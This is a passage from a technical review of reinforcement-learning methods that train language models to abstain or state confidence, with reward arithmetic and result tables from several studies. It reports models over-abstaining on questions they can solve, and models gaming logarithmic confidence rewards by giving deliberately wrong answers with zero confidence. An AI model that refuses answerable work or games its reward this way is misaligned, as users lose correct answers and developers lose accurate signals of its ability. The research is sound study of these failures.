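| Response | Reward | Easy question: number | Easy question: advantage | Hard question: number | Hard question: advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 1 | 6 | +0.54 | 0 | – |
| Abstention | 0 | 1 | −0.90 | 2 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | −1 | 1 | −2.33 | 6 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.625 on the easy question and −0.75 on the hard one. An abstention earns 0 on either question, which is below the average for the easy one and above the average for the hard one. Training therefore discourages abstention on the easy question and encourages it on the hard one, although nobody has labelled the questions by difficulty.

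In general, abstaining scores above the group average when wrong answers outnumber right ones. If the hard group had one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention would still have an advantage of +0.71 and the right answer would have +2.12, so training would encourage both.

A right-or-wrong reward would give all eight responses to the hard question the same score, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that question. On the easy question, the reward would penalise the abstention as heavily as the wrong answer.

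The algorithm makes abstention more probable on questions that the model usually fails, without measuring the model's confidence. The model may learn to recognise these questions by its low confidence or by something else, such as an obscure topic. Finding out which requires testing it on different questions.

### How the mix of groups sets the abstention rate

As Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, the share of abstentions rose in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups with abstentions and at least one right answer. They say the second kind of group always penalises abstention, but the example with one right answer and five wrong ones is an exception. Still, their curves show that the same reward raised abstention on some questions and lowered it on others. The overall abstention rate therefore depends on how many groups of each kind the training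 questions produce.

On Natural Questions, training favoured abstaining too strongly. Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question from two untrained models and looked at the groups that mixed abstentions with other responses. Most of these groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so the first training steps mainly taught the model to abstain. When they updated Llama on small batches of 64, it soon abstained on everything. Every response then earned a reward of 0, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. They call this the abstention trap.

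Larger batches prevented the complete collapse, though accuracy still dropped early in training. With the ternary reward, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, declined 83% of the questions after training, up from 32.5% before. Its share of right answers fell from 23% to 12%.

### How hard questions can silence easy ones

Chow's rule should prevent this, because a model following it abstains only when answering would lose points on average. But Che and colleagues prove that gradual training can lead a model to abstain even on questions it can solve. The first condition is that answering every question would lose points on average. Suppose a model solves 95% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, and 30% of the training questions are easy. If it answers everything, it gets 35.5% right and averages −0.29 points per question. It would do best by answering only the easy questions,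 for an average of 0.27.

The proof also requires that abstention be a separate action and that decisions on different questions depend on shared parameters with a limited range. Because the parameters are shared, the many hard questions also make the model less likely to answer the easy ones. If every question had its own parameter, the model would learn the right decision for each.

The next step explains why the model doesn't recover. Let *a* be the probability that it answers, controlled by an internal score *v* through the logistic function, *a* = 1/(1 + e^−*v*). A small change in *v* changes *a* in proportion to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000. If answering a question scores *m* on average, the reward moves *v* with a force of

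*a*(1 − *a*) × *m*

On easy questions *m* is positive, so this force favours answering, but it is tiny once the model has almost stopped answering.

Developers often add a second force, a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This KL anchor ought to pull the model back towards answering. If *v*₀ is the original score and β the strength of the penalty, its pull is

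β × *a*(1 − *a*) × (*v*₀ − *v*)

The same factor appears in both expressions, so the anchor's effect vanishes as the answering rate *a* approaches zero, which is when it is most needed. A stronger anchor has more effect at first but doesn't prevent this. Reversing the KL divergence would keep the answering rate above a floor, but that isn't the usual practice.

The collapse can also look like steady improvement on the reward curve. A model that answers everything has a negative average reward, and each answer it stops giving brings the average closer to zero. Che and colleagues show that the reward approaches zero roughly as one over the training time. Developers therefore need to monitor coverage on easy questions separately.

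### How group normalisation moves the threshold

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes another problem when answers are rare. Suppose seven of eight responses are abstentions and one is an answer. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. A penalty of 4 gives the same −2.65 as a penalty of 1, because it also makes the standard deviation four times larger.

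Answering therefore has a positive average advantage in these groups whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so the effective threshold is 50% whatever penalty the developer chose. With a penalty of 4, the threshold should be 80%, and an answer with a 60% chance of being right should lose 1 point on average. But in these groups its average advantage is +0.53, so training encourages it.

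When answers are common, the penalty does affect the direction of training, so for questions between 50% and 80%, training lowers the answering rate when it is high and raises it when it is very low. Che and colleagues calculate that the rate settles at roughly one answer per group, so the group size, not the penalty, determines how often the model abstains on these questions. The common technique of discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones doesn't fix the collapse.

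### Tests of the collapse

Che and colleagues tested the predictions on factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They first trained only a four-parameter gate on top of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Once answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 produced the same changes, as predicted.

They then trained the full model on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering every question would be a losing strategy. The model's first token had to signal either an answer or an abstention, so they could read the probability of answering directly. On 500 new questions from the easier group, the median probability fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so training had suppressed answering without removing the knowledge.

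A control run removed the rewards for the harder questions and kept everything else the same. The median probability of answering the easier questions stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the harder questions caused the abstention on the easier ones. These runs used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalisation was not the cause.

In a single run, the 7B version also collapsed within ten steps. It almost never answered for about 6,000 steps, then recovered before step 8,000. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so it still abstained on many questions it could solve. Such a late recovery is consistent with the theory, but few developers would keep training for thousands of steps in the hope of one.

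In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the ternary reward did not lead to complete abstention. Che and colleagues suggest that the training questions may have been easy enough for a model to gain reward by answering all of them. This explanation fits the runs with retrieved documents, where the untrained Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones. But without the documents, both untrained models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and neither abstained completely after training. Giving more wrong answers than right ones is necessary for a collapse into complete abstention, but doesn't guarantee it within an ordinary training run.

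### Rewards that depend on the model's success

Gao and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by changing the reward based on whether the model can currently solve the question. If at least one of the model's eight attempts is right, a right answer earns 1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, an abstention earns 1 and an answer earns −1.

This reward sets a lower threshold for answering than the ternary reward does. Suppose the other seven responses are all answers, each with a chance *s* of being right. Answering earns 1 with probability *s* and −1 otherwise. Abstaining earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − *s*)⁷, and −1 otherwise. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward once *s* exceeds about 20%, so the reward favours many answers that are probably wrong.

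The threshold also depends on how many times the model tries each question. With four attempts instead of eight, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 32%, because a solvable question more often looks unsolvable. In the experiments, the model trained with four attempts abstained on 57% of questions, compared with 41% for the model trained with eight. Sixteen attempts gave about the same result as eight.

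Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the new reward and half use the right-or-wrong reward, which improves accuracy without encouraging abstention. In the second, all questions use the new reward. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because there were no abstentions left to reward in the second stage.

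The table compares the two rewards after training Llama on Natural Questions. The last three columns give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Test set | Right before training | Before training | Ternary reward | Success-dependent reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 39% | 39 / 55 / 6 | 35 / 12 / 54 | 43 / 17 / 41 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 56% | 56 / 44 / 0 | 39 / 4 / 57 | 58 / 10 / 33 |
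| TriviaQA | 72% | 72 / 27 / 1 | 61 / 6 / 32 | 68 / 9 / 24 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions with options) | 82% | 82 / 18 / 0 | 72 / 10 / 18 | 80 / 11 / 9 |

The success-dependent reward preserved more right answers on every set and still removed most of the wrong ones on the first three. The ternary model's abstentions were particularly harmful on BioASQ, where it declined 57% of the questions although the untrained model could answer more than half correctly. However, all three new sets were easier for Llama than Natural Questions, so the results show that abstention learned on harder questions need not ruin performance on easier ones, but they don't test the move to harder questions.

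Wei and colleagues also tried making the reward depend on success, with less benefit. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. Adding a reward for abstaining on those questions to the ternary reward lowered the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones from 25.6 to 23.2, averaged across four benchmarks. They suggest that the marks went out of date as the model learned. Estimating success from the current group of eight attempts avoids this, but the estimate is much rougher than one from 256.

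### Training on questions that are too easy

Conversely, if the model nearly always solves the training questions, almost every group favours answering, and the model may stop abstaining before it is given a hard question.

Gao and colleagues tested this with their success-dependent reward. They had the untrained Llama answer each training question ten times, then built one training set that it got right about 90% of the time and another that it got right about 10% of the time. After training on each, they tested the model on Natural Questions:

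| Training questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (about 90% right) | 48.5% | 51.0% | 0.5% | 49% |
| Ordinary (about 40% right) | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% |
| Hard (about 10% right) | 43.0% | 18.4% | 38.6% | 70% |

This is the most direct test of whether abstention learned from a reward transfers from easy to hard questions, and the result is clearly negative. Training on easy questions removed the little abstention that Llama had shown before, while training on hard questions worked almost as well as training on the ordinary mix. All the questions came from the same source, so an unfamiliar subject or format probably doesn't explain the failure.

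The reward explains much of the failure, because it rewards abstaining only if every attempt in a group is wrong. On a question that the model solves 90% of the time, eight independent attempts would all fail in only one of 100 million groups. The right-or-wrong reward in the first stage probably made the failure worse, since it never favours abstaining.

Gao and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with the plain ternary reward, but the arithmetic suggests the outcome would be the same. If a group has one abstention and seven answers, each 90% likely to be right, wrong answers outnumber right ones in about 3 of every 1,000 such groups. In nearly all the others, training discourages the abstention. Zhou and colleagues saw a comparable loss after training on the Easy TimeQA questions, few of which were unanswerable.

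A developer might raise the penalty so that errors matter more on an easy set. At 90% accuracy, however, a penalty above 9 gives answering every question a negative expected reward, which is the first condition for the collapse. With a lower penalty, answering a typical question still has a positive expected reward. This is also an inference, since neither Gao and colleagues nor Che and colleagues trained with high penalties on an easy set. A safer approach is to include questions that the model gets wrong.

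### The ternary reward on harder questions

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of moderate difficulty for their models, and tested on three others. One of them, MuSiQue, is much harder because each question requires several linked facts. These are the results for Llama without retrieved documents:

| Test set | Right before training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
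| CRAG | 40.1% | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 43.9% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 25.3% | 59% |
| HotpotQA | 34.0% | 33.2% | 18.9% | 47.9% | 64% |
| MuSiQue | 10.5% | 8.2% | 16.0% | 75.8% | 34% |

The habit of abstaining carried over to MuSiQue. The model abstained far more than on CRAG, and its confident-error rate stayed at 16%, whereas before training it had answered 65% of MuSiQue questions wrongly. A fixed threshold did much worse for Gemma when Gu and colleagues moved from school problems to competition problems.

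Yet two-thirds of the answers it gave were wrong. Under its own reward, it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Qwen2.5-7B abstained more often, on 91% of MuSiQue questions, but its accuracy on the questions it answered still fell from 74% on CRAG to 40% on MuSiQue.

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with a reward that treated abstentions as errors, and that model answered every question. Compared with it, the ternary model gave 10% fewer right answers and 72% fewer wrong ones on CRAG, and 50% fewer right answers and 81% fewer wrong ones on MuSiQue, the harder set. The two models differ in more than abstention, so this is only a rough measure, but it suggests that the cause was a weaker signal as well as a badly placed threshold.

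Changing the type of question can evidently harm abstention as much as making the questions harder. Natural Questions was no harder than CRAG for the untrained model, but the trained model abstained less on it and made nearly twice as many confident errors.

Wei and colleagues also report results on a set of CRAG questions chosen because almost no method answered them correctly. The ternary model, this time with retrieved documents, abstained on 84.5% of these questions and answered the other 15.5% wrongly. Some of the other methods answered nearly all of them wrongly. This is good evidence that the model can tell very hard questions from easier ones within the benchmark it trained on.

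The ternary reward also did less harm than R-Tuning on easier questions in a new subject. On GSM8K, the model trained with the ternary reward declined 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3%, although the untrained model could solve 83%.

### Stating a confidence and abstaining afterwards

A developer can avoid both the abstention trap and its opposite by leaving abstention out of training. The model answers every question and states its confidence. After training, the developer withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold, and can change that threshold without retraining the model.

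In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) reward the model for both its answer and its stated confidence. If the stated confidence is *c*, the reward is 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. The squared terms are the Brier score, which is the squared error of the stated confidence. At 80% confidence, the reward is 0.96 for a right answer and −0.64 for a wrong one. At 20%, the rewards are 0.36 and −0.04.

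If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model earns the highest average reward by stating *p* as its confidence. That average is *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is less than an honest attempt earns on average. But the difference is tiny on very hard questions, where an honest attempt with a 5% chance of success earns an average of only 0.0025. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than confidence.

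Some other confidence rewards do encourage deliberate errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 + ln *c* and a wrong one ln(1 − *c*), where *c* is the model's stated confidence. If the model has a 30% chance of being right and reports that chance honestly, it scores −0.31 on average. It would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state almost no confidence in it, which scores close to 0. This is true whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%, so the reward discourages effort on hard questions.

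Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a small prediction game. They gave the model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and had it predict the next draw. It learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time under the logarithmic reward, but under the Brier reward it made real predictions and got 34% right. They did not see the model give up this way on HotpotQA. However, *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models do give up selectively on some practical datasets when the reward allows it.

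Tan and colleagues also prove that any weighted average of scores across all thresholds in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues is a reward that encourages honest stated confidence. The scheme sets a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer at threshold *t*. A response with 70% confidence counts as an answer at thresholds below 70% and as an abstention at those above.

With a weight of 2(1 − *t*) on each threshold, the average is exactly the Brier reward above. Training on stated confidence is therefore like training with ternary rewards at every penalty, except that the model doesn't have to stop answering. But low thresholds get more weight, and those above 80%, which matter most when errors are harmful, get only 4% of the total.

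### Stated confidence compared with abstention training

Damani and colleagues compared their method with abstention training on Qwen2.5-7B. They used HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs of text and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of them. The abstention-trained model earned 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which again gives a threshold of 50%. The last two columns average six other datasets:

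| Training | HotpotQA: ranking (AUROC) | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: ranking (AUROC) | Other sets: calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for abstaining | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Reward for stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained on stated confidence did better on every measure, though its accuracy on HotpotQA was about the same. But the abstention-trained model had never been trained to state its confidence, and the test prompt told it never to abstain. The experiment shows that abstention training is a poor way to teach a model to report its confidence, but not which model would make fewer confident errors if each could abstain in its own way.

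The averages also hide large differences between datasets. These are the results for the model trained on stated confidence, from the easiest set to the hardest:

| Test set | Accuracy | Ranking (AUROC) | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| HotpotQA | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
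| GPQA | 42% | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.60 | 0.34 |

On the altered HotpotQA questions, which resemble the training set, the model got 44% right. Calibration was best on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, where accuracy was somewhat higher, and worst on the easiest set, CommonsenseQA, and the hardest, SimpleQA. If nearly all the calibration errors on each of these last two sets lie in one direction, as they probably do, the model's average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA. Its confidence was thus lower on harder questions, but by much too little, so it was underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

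The model's confidence scores also did a poor job of ranking right answers above wrong ones on GPQA and SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, they had a mean squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.11 for stating 12% confidence every time. A developer could improve the calibration with labelled SimpleQA questions, but with an AUROC of 0.60, the model would still have to withhold many right answers to withhold most of the wrong ones.

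### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. They trained the first estimate to match the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and the second to predict whether the particular answer is right. They also rewarded correct answers.

They trained two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the second estimate on three other subjects:

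| Test set | 7B: accuracy | 7B: AUROC | 7B: calibration error | 30B: accuracy | 30B: AUROC | 30B: calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New mathematics problems | 78% | 0.81 | 0.028 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.022 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.81 | 0.082 | 57% | 0.86 | 0.111 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.59 | 0.093 | 58% | 0.73 | 0.025 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.67 | 0.296 | 5% | 0.67 | 0.399 |

The other three sets were harder for both models than the mathematics problems. The confidence ranking held on TriviaQA and, for the larger model, much of it held on GPQA. The smaller model's average confidence on GPQA was close to its accuracy, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so no threshold would make it very useful there.

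SimpleQA was again the worst case for calibration. The models got one question in twenty right, but their average confidence was probably around 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger. A developer can't tell from these averages how many wrong answers would pass a 50% confidence cut-off chosen on mathematics, and would have to measure that on labelled questions.

Using two estimates helped most on unfamiliar questions. Finlay and colleagues also trained models with the two targets swapped, so that the final estimate had to match the success rate of the whole group. For the 7B model, this made almost no difference to calibration on mathematics, so a developer who tested only on mathematics would have had no reason to prefer either version. On SimpleQA, however, the calibration error was 0.529 with the targets swapped, compared with 0.296 without the swap.

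Reasoning also gave the models some new evidence about their answers. On the three other subjects, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points between the two estimates when its answer was right, and fell by an average of 4 when it was wrong. These changes are modest, and the model often remained too confident after a wrong answer on SimpleQA.

### Which designs have faced harder questions

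Researchers have tested both the ternary reward and stated confidence on harder questions, but never in the same experiment. Wei and colleagues measured abstentions on MuSiQue, while Damani and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues measured how well stated confidence matched accuracy and ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Both methods remained somewhat informative on the harder questions, but neither stayed as accurate or as well calibrated. A practical advantage of stated confidence is that a developer can reset the threshold using a few labelled hard questions, without retraining the model.

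The success-dependent reward transferred well from harder questions to easier ones but failed in its one test from easy to hard. Che and colleagues' alternative also trains confidence and applies the threshold later. It uses a linear probe to read confidence from the model's internal activations, and it increased both coverage and accuracy on the mixture where abstention training had collapsed. They tested it on the same kinds of question as in training.

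None of the stated-confidence experiments used a training set as easy as the one on which Gao and colleagues' model stopped abstaining. For mathematics training, Damani and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues both chose problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved at most 70% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time on its training set could be well calibrated there by always stating 90% confidence. These experiments did not test whether such a model would lower its confidence on hard questions.

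## Does the order or mix of difficulty in training matter?

A curriculum is a plan for the order of a model's training examples, usually from easy to hard. Suppose the developer from the opening example manages to label some olympiad problems as well as the school arithmetic. The developer can train on the arithmetic only, on the arithmetic and then the olympiad problems, on the two in reverse order, or on a uniform mix of both throughout. The last three options use the same problems, so any difference in their results comes from the order. Comparing them with the first option shows whether the hard problems were worth labelling.

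Most experiments on the order or mix of difficulty in training score models on right answers and don't let them abstain. They are still useful background, because which questions a model should decline depends on which ones it can answer.

### Easy training data on hard tests

In 2024, Hase and colleagues compared training on easy data with training on hard data, mainly using Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta. In the lightest form of training, they put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. They also fitted linear classifiers to the model's activations and fine-tuned a small set of added weights, with 160 examples each time. They then tested the model only on hard questions and calculated

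share of the gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the accuracy on the hard test after training on easy data, hard data or no data. For example, if the model gets 40% right without training, 50% after hard training and 48% after easy training, then easy training recovers 80% of the gap.

On four datasets of science questions, general knowledge and school mathematics, easy examples in the prompt recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Fine-tuning gave similar results except in mathematics, where easy data did worse. Easy examples helped less as the difference in difficulty between them and the test questions grew. On college science questions, 8th-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and 3rd-grade examples recovered 57%.

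Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, so the difficulty of the examples matters little. Easy data can even work better if hard questions are mislabelled more often. In one test, training on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions with 20% wrong.

### Training on one difficulty level at a time

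Kordi and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion. For each of six datasets, including GSM8K and MATH, they collected published results from between 4,354 and 5,870 language models and used item response theory to give every question a difficulty score. They sorted each dataset by this score and split it into ten equal levels. For each level, they fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on that level alone and tested them on the other nine.

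Training helped most on difficulty levels close to the training level, and helped less as the gap grew. Some models became less accurate than they were before training. After training on the easiest level of MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-14B did well on nearby levels but poorly on the harder half. Transfer from hard to easy questions was also limited, and on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones.

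Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to how each group measured difficulty. Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures, most of which correlate only weakly with what models get wrong. Even the number of reasoning steps, which correlated with model difficulty on GSM8K (rank correlation 0.49), did not on MATH (−0.08). A "hard" test chosen by a human measure can therefore contain many questions that are easy for a model, which makes transfer look better than it is. Grouping questions into only two or three levels of difficulty also hides the large gaps that appear with ten.

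This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried a measure based on models' own errors and still found good transfer. The training differed too. Hase and colleagues used a few examples to draw answers out of a base model, which has had no training in following instructions. Kordi and colleagues ran five passes of full fine-tuning on models that already followed instructions, so there was less to draw out and a greater chance of damaging the model.

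The two groups also made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy data with training on hard data, whereas Kordi and colleagues compared each with no training. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Kordi and colleagues saw almost no gain from training at any difficulty level. In such a case, easy data can match hard data simply because neither helps.

Kordi and colleagues' difficulty measure is more relevant to abstention, and their results give a developer little reason to assume that training on one level will carry over to a much harder one. They trained only on single levels, so their results don't show whether a curriculum built on their difficulty scores would do better.

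### Changing the order without adding data

A fair test of training order has to keep the total amount of training the same. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*. They trained a small model of 107 million parameters from scratch so that they knew everything it had seen. The problems were invented stories in which people sell, lend, break and repair objects. A story's depth, from 1 to 10, is the number of events that affect the object in question. Its complexity, from 1 to 6, reflects how many other people and objects are there as distractions.

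The model was first trained on shallow, simple stories, then given reinforcement learning on 220,000 tasks in different orders. The uniform mix used all six complexity levels throughout, while the easy-to-hard curriculum used levels 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6. An answer counted as correct only if its reasoning steps were also correct.

The uniform mix beat the three-stage curriculum by 3.7 percentage points when the curriculum ordered the stories by complexity and by 6.1 points when it ordered them by depth. Nearly all of the gap came from tasks that required following an object forward through the story or working out a missing event. On tasks about family relationships, the two schedules scored within a point of each other. Dividing the curriculum into more stages made it worse.

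Training on easy stories first favoured the hard ones, and training on hard stories first favoured the easy ones, but neither order did as well overall as the uniform mix. The researchers think the last stage has the most influence because no later training overwrites it. Replaying some earlier problems as 20% of the data in later stages mainly helped the model keep its skill on the easier stories.

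These results come from one run per schedule, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues warn against treating gaps of a few points as a reliable ranking. They also note that other studies found gains from easy-to-hard curricula, but didn't fix the total budget. The effect of order may also differ for reward models. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) trained reward models on comparisons of increasing difficulty and found that reversed and shuffled orders did worse.

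### When the right response changes during training

Results about problem-solving skill may not apply to abstention, because "I don't know" labels go out of date as the model improves. Training on a label made in the first week may teach the model to decline a problem it can solve by the third week.

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then tested it on questions it had been weak on. Its score rose on up to 69% of the weak MMLU questions, but only 12% to 23% of the weak TriviaQA questions.

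The 69% overstates the problem because the MMLU score was the probability the model gave to the right option. A rise from 20% to 21% counted as an improvement, even though the model would still get the question wrong. The TriviaQA score was the number of right answers in ten attempts, which often stays the same when the probability changes slightly. These scoring methods may explain part of the difference between the two datasets.

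Zhu, Ma and colleagues then removed the improving questions from the "I don't know" examples. They also tried selecting examples by certainty, keeping the failed questions on which the model was least certain and the solved ones on which it was most certain. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on new MMLU questions:

| "I don't know" examples | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
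| No training | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0% | 67% |
| Chosen from all failed questions | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 75% |
| Improving questions removed | 62.1% | 18.4% | 19.5% | 77% |
| Selected by certainty | 57.5% | 15.3% | 27.2% | 79% |
| Both changes | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 85% |

Removing the questions on which the model was improving made its remaining answers more reliable, but the model declined more questions and gave fewer right answers. If out-of-date labels were the main cause of over-abstention, it should have given more right answers. The labels do go out of date, but this experiment is weak evidence that outdated labels explain much of the over-abstention.

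Reinforcement learning largely avoids the problem if the reward depends on the model's current answers. In supervised training, the developer can make new labels between stages. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) does this with Qwen2.5-1.5B. After the first training stage, it adds harder problems from the AIME mathematics competition, samples several answers to each from the updated model, and labels a problem as one to decline only if every answer is wrong.

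### An experiment on the order of abstention training

Few experiments arrange abstention data by difficulty. Wen and colleagues suggested, as future research, starting with simple cases of abstention during pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, tested a curriculum on problems that a user reveals over several messages. More messages make a problem harder, because models tend to answer before they have all the information and then fail to correct themselves.

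The training used mathematics and programming problems and had three stages:

1. The model gets each problem in a single message, and its average reward sets a baseline.
2. The problem arrives in two messages, then three, up to five. The model moves to the next length when its average reward reaches a set share of the baseline, normally 80%.
3. The lengths vary at random for up to 100 further steps.

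From the second stage on, the researchers withheld some of the pieces in a tenth of the conversations, and in those the model earned its reward only by abstaining. A second run skipped the curriculum and used the random lengths from the start.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B. The third column is accuracy on complete problems that arrive in pieces, as a percentage of accuracy when the model sees all the pieces together:

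| Training | Incomplete problems declined | Accuracy kept | Steps before the random stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.0% | 58.8% | – |
| Random lengths only | 57.8% | 63.2% | 0 |
| Curriculum, 100% of baseline | 64.3% | 65.6% | over 1,000 |
| Curriculum, 90% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 470 |
| Curriculum, 80% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 90 |
| Curriculum, 70% | 60.7% | 62.1% | 70 |
| Curriculum, 60% | 47.6% | 40.9% | 40 |

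With the normal setting, the curriculum raised correct abstentions by 11 percentage points compared with training on random lengths, and it also preserved more accuracy. However, the curriculum model had already trained for 90 steps before it reached the random stage, so the two models differed in the amount of training as well as the order. The extra training can't fully explain the improvement, since the fastest curriculum also had extra steps and did worse than no curriculum.

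That last result is strange because the fastest curriculum entered the same random stage as the run without a curriculum after only 40 steps, so the two models should have ended up fairly similar. The rushed start may have done lasting harm, but each setting has only one score, so chance differences between runs could also explain much of the pattern.

Li and colleagues also varied the share of incomplete problems in training, and on these conversations a modest share was enough to teach the model to decline most incomplete test problems. With none, the trained model declined only 17.4% of them, fewer than before training. It declined 68.4% with a 10% share, 72.8% with 30%, and 92.8% with 50%. But at 50%, the accuracy kept fell to 27.4%, because the model also abstained on many complete problems. These results fill part of the gap left by Zhou and colleagues, who tried only two proportions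 in their experiment with questions about dates.

The incomplete problems were unanswerable rather than too difficult, so the experiment provides little evidence about abstaining on an olympiad problem. The evidence on how training order affects abstention on hard problems is indirect. Gao and colleagues' Llama model stopped abstaining when they trained it on easy questions. In another of their runs, the first stage gave no reward for abstaining, and the model made no abstentions that the second stage could reinforce. Training on easy questions first could fail in the same way, because the model may no longer abstain by the time it reaches the hard ones. If training starts with hard questions, the model may instead learn to decline everything, leaving no answers to reward when it reaches the easy ones.

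A mix presents easy and hard questions throughout training, but some proportions are risky. Che and colleagues' models stopped answering easy questions while training on a mix in which answering everything would have lost points. Together, these results support including hard questions from the start and tracking how often the model declines easy ones, but they don't support any particular order.

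### Losing abstention in later training

Developers often continue to train a model after it has learned to abstain, for example to add new facts or improve its reasoning. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first checked that Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B could abstain appropriately. They then fine-tuned both models on new facts, taken from two sets of invented records and from news stories that appeared after the models' training data ended. Finally, they asked unrelated questions that the models had no way of answering.

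Ordinary full fine-tuning taught the models the new facts almost perfectly but removed abstention completely. Human judges found no appropriate abstentions from either model, with any of the three sets. In one example, the models were asked about a death announced in April 2025, that of Pope Francis. The original Llama model replied that it had no information about it. The fine-tuned model, which had learned only invented records, answered that a 14-year-old boy had died.

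Mixing other data into the training, a form of replay, preserved much more abstention, with models abstaining appropriately on 49% to 81% of the questions, depending on the model and the facts. Shen and colleagues' own method reached 95% to 100%. It changes only a random subset of the model's weights. It also copies each training example with an invented name in place of the real subject, and penalises the model for responding to the copy differently from how the original model would. This teaches the model, without any examples of abstention, that a fact about one person doesn't apply to everyone with a similar description.

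The loss may affect the model's confidence signal as well as its willingness to abstain. The Llama model's activations for well-known facts and for invented people formed separate groups before fine-tuning but overlapped afterwards. However, Shen and colleagues plotted only a few main directions in the activations, so the distinction could survive in others. Li and Gu's payphone training, by contrast, left the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions intact.

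The content of the later examples matters too. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) compared two ways of labelling training questions that a model didn't know. With the real answers as labels, the model's accuracy on the test questions it answered fell from 43.0% to 38.8% as training continued. With "I don't know" as the label, this accuracy stayed at 61.8%, but by the end the model answered only 55.6% of the test questions, so it got about 34% of the whole test right.

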